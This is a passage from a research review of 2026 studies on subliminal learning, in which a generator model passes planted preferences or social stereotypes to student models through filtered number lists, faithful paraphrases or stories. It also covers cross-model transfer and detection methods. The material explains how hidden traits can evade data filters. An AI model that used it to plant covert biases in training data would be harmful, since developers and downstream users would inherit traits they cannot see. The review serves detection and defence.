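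*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect was weak when the LoRA adapter's rank was very low or very high, and that it disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) showed that the weakness at low ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, a rank-1 student trained on 25,800 lists from a generator with a cat prompt named cats 87% of the time. A student trained with ordinary fine-tuning did so only 3% of the time, but it also acquired a strong preference for cats when trained on 500,000 lists.

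The effect therefore does not require LoRA, though LoRA makes it appear with far less data. But CultureManager's adapters are each trained on only about 1,000 examples, a tenth of the smallest dataset that Feng and colleagues used.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. Before training, one student chose wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, it chose them 97.9% of the time when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but 13.0% of the time with no system prompt. A developer who tests a student with a different system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

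### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Fine-tuning on text that a model has rewritten is much more common than fine-tuning on lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a preference can pass to a student through faithful paraphrases. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was both the generator and the student. Claude wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. The generator was given a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal. It then paraphrased each sentence several times, and the student trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases. A control student trained on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the system prompt.

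In a second test, the sentences to be paraphrased were hostile to the animal. For example, the generator with the dolphin prompt had to paraphrase a claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies". The table gives the percentage of answers that named the animal, over 50 questions asked 200 times each.

| Original sentences | Animal | Before training | Control student | Student of the prompted generator | Difference between students |
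|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | +19.1 |
| Unrelated | Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | +11.1 |
| Unrelated | Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | +3.6 |
| Unrelated | Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | +2.6 |
| Unrelated | Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | +2.1 |
| Critical of dolphins | Dolphin | 31.8 | 34.4 | 52.5 | +18.1 |
| Critical of eagles | Eagle | 14.0 | 13.5 | 26.3 | +12.8 |

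The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Earlier trials with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, showed no effect. The largest gains were for the animals the model already named most often, so a planted preference may pass more easily when it strengthens an existing one.

Criticism of the animal made almost no difference. It didn't reduce the control students' preference for the animal either, probably because they were learning to paraphrase the claims, not to agree with them. The visible content would probably have much more influence on a student that learns to answer "True" to a claim about Ostrania.

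#### How faithful were the paraphrases?

GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for fidelity, and Gisler and colleagues discarded those scoring 0.95 or lower. For the unrelated sentences, a program also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal, such as "ocean" for dolphins or "wings" for eagles. GPT-5-mini then rescored a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected only 1% to 2%.

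The team told the second judge to look for softened criticism in paraphrases of the critical sentences. They then read the paraphrases that judge rejected and found seven about dolphins that softened or reversed the original, or 0.3% of the accepted sample. In one, "brutal predators" became "fierce hunters". At that rate, a training set of 10,000 would include about 30 such sentences, which seems too few to cause an 18-point rise, and they can't explain the results for unrelated sentences.

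Some difference in tone may remain. The eagle paraphrases of unrelated sentences used "adventures" 12 times and "harmony" ten times, and the control paraphrases used neither. A few such differences will occur by chance among thousands of words, and a cheerful tone has no obvious connection to eagles. But both judges were language models, and no human checked a random sample for fidelity.

### What a filter can't find in a single example

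The faithfulness filters compare one example with its source, and most of these paraphrases would presumably pass them. The signal seems to lie in many small choices between acceptable wordings. Suppose each sentence has two equally faithful paraphrases. A neutral generator chooses each half the time, while a generator with a planted preference chooses its favored one 52% of the time. A single paraphrase is almost no evidence of which generator wrote it. But over 10,000 sentences, the second generator will choose the favored wording about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, and chance alone would rarely change the count by more than 100.

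Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The test needs to be broad, because Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students often learned a neighbouring trait. For example, a generator told to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the planted one.

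Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same generator, each for a different task, and compare how the weights change. The trait should appear to a similar degree in every copy, while the skills vary with the task. Roughly, the method scores each direction of change by

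average change / variance of the change

If three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the trait's direction, the score is 150. If they move by 2, 4 and 6 in the direction of a skill, the score is only 1.5, although the changes are larger. In tests with a Qwen model, the method found planted animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. But it always returns some direction, so a developer still has to check whether that direction is a trait. The method might also miss a stereotype that affects only stories about one country, because the stereotype would not appear equally in every task.

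### Social bias in harmless-looking text

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, studied stereotypes instead of favourite animals. They deliberately biased their generators, had them write stories and computer programs, and filtered out any direct or indirect reference to the group concerned. Students trained on the remaining text still gave more stereotyped answers to BBQ questions whose right answer is "unknown".

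The bias score combines how often the student answers wrongly with how strongly its wrong answers favour the stereotype. Averaged over four stereotypes, the score rose by 16 to 25 points after training on stories, depending on the model, and by 3 to 16 points after training on programs. The largest rise was for a stereotype about Muslims. General abilities stayed largely intact.

These figures are close to a worst case, because each is the highest score reached during training and the generator and student mostly came from the same model family. The main comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so some of the rise could come from fine-tuning itself. Li and colleagues had found that even a neutral prompt can produce data that makes a student more biased. The stories may also have contained hints that the filters missed, which would fit the stories' stronger effect. Cho and colleagues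 report that a statistical screening method could partly detect the affected data.

### When the generator and student are different models

In CultureManager's main tests, GPT-4o writes the data and a Llama model learns from it. Most experiments on subliminal learning provide little evidence about such a pair. Feng and colleagues found that numbers could pass a preference from one base model to a different one, but only weakly. Tang and colleagues studied this more systematically with small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in those cases.

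| Generator and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's language got worse. Sharing a model mattered less when the student learned from the generator's probabilities for every possible next token. Developers who buy text from a commercial model usually train on the text alone, which is closer to the number experiment.

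Traits can pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues gave generators a preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and filtered out answers that referred to it. The preference could still pass to students from other families. But Feng and colleagues recount that later work found subtle traces of the preference in the answers, which people and LLM judges could often identify. For GPT-4o and Llama, the greater risk is therefore probably a slight slant in the meaning of the text, which a careful reader might notice.

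These tests of preference for a country and a religion, along with Zhao and Zhong's study of cities, come closest to testing cultural attitudes. In the city study, a generator's preference for one city tended to raise the student's preference for other cities in the same part of the world. But the generator and student were the same model, and a preference for a city is not the same as an attitude toward the people who live there.

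The experiments also gave the teacher one strong preference at a time, such as a love of dolphins set by the system prompt. GPT-4o's own assumptions about Chinese or Iranian people are weaker and mixed with many others. They could still pass to a student, but these experiments can't show how much.

### Passive and active inheritance

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, studied traits that nobody had deliberately put in the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models on answers that either the same model or a different one had written to 52,000 ordinary instructions. They call the resulting changes passive inheritance. Measures of toxicity rose by 8% to 40% in five of the six students. One student's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7 to 13.9.

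Some students became less biased after learning from a more biased model, so measuring a generator's bias is not enough to predict the student's. When the students judged other models' answers, however, their choices moved closer to those of the model that had written their training data. The answers they trained on could contain visible traces of all these traits, so the study doesn't show that anything passed subliminally.

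Active inheritance uses the same influence on purpose. For each prompt, the developer collects several answers from one or more models, scores them for a chosen property f, and trains the student on

the answer y with the highest f(prompt, y)

or the lowest, for a property such as toxicity. This needs only the generated text, so it works with commercial models. It lengthened students' answers by up to 116%, raised the diversity of their vocabulary by up to 43%, and reduced toxicity by up to 40%. For cultural data, f could reward answers that keep a qualifier such as "in some regions".

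The method can select only for what f measures. A program can count words, but scoring stereotyping would probably require an LLM judge. If all the candidates come from one generator, they may share whatever habits of wording carry a hidden trait, so choosing the least toxic candidate won't necessarily remove the trait. Candidates from several models might dilute a trait that only one of them has.

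Selecting text can also introduce a trait. Feng and colleagues confirmed that a student could acquire a preference for owls from existing answers that a program had only selected. A developer who selects answers for one property should therefore test the student for others.
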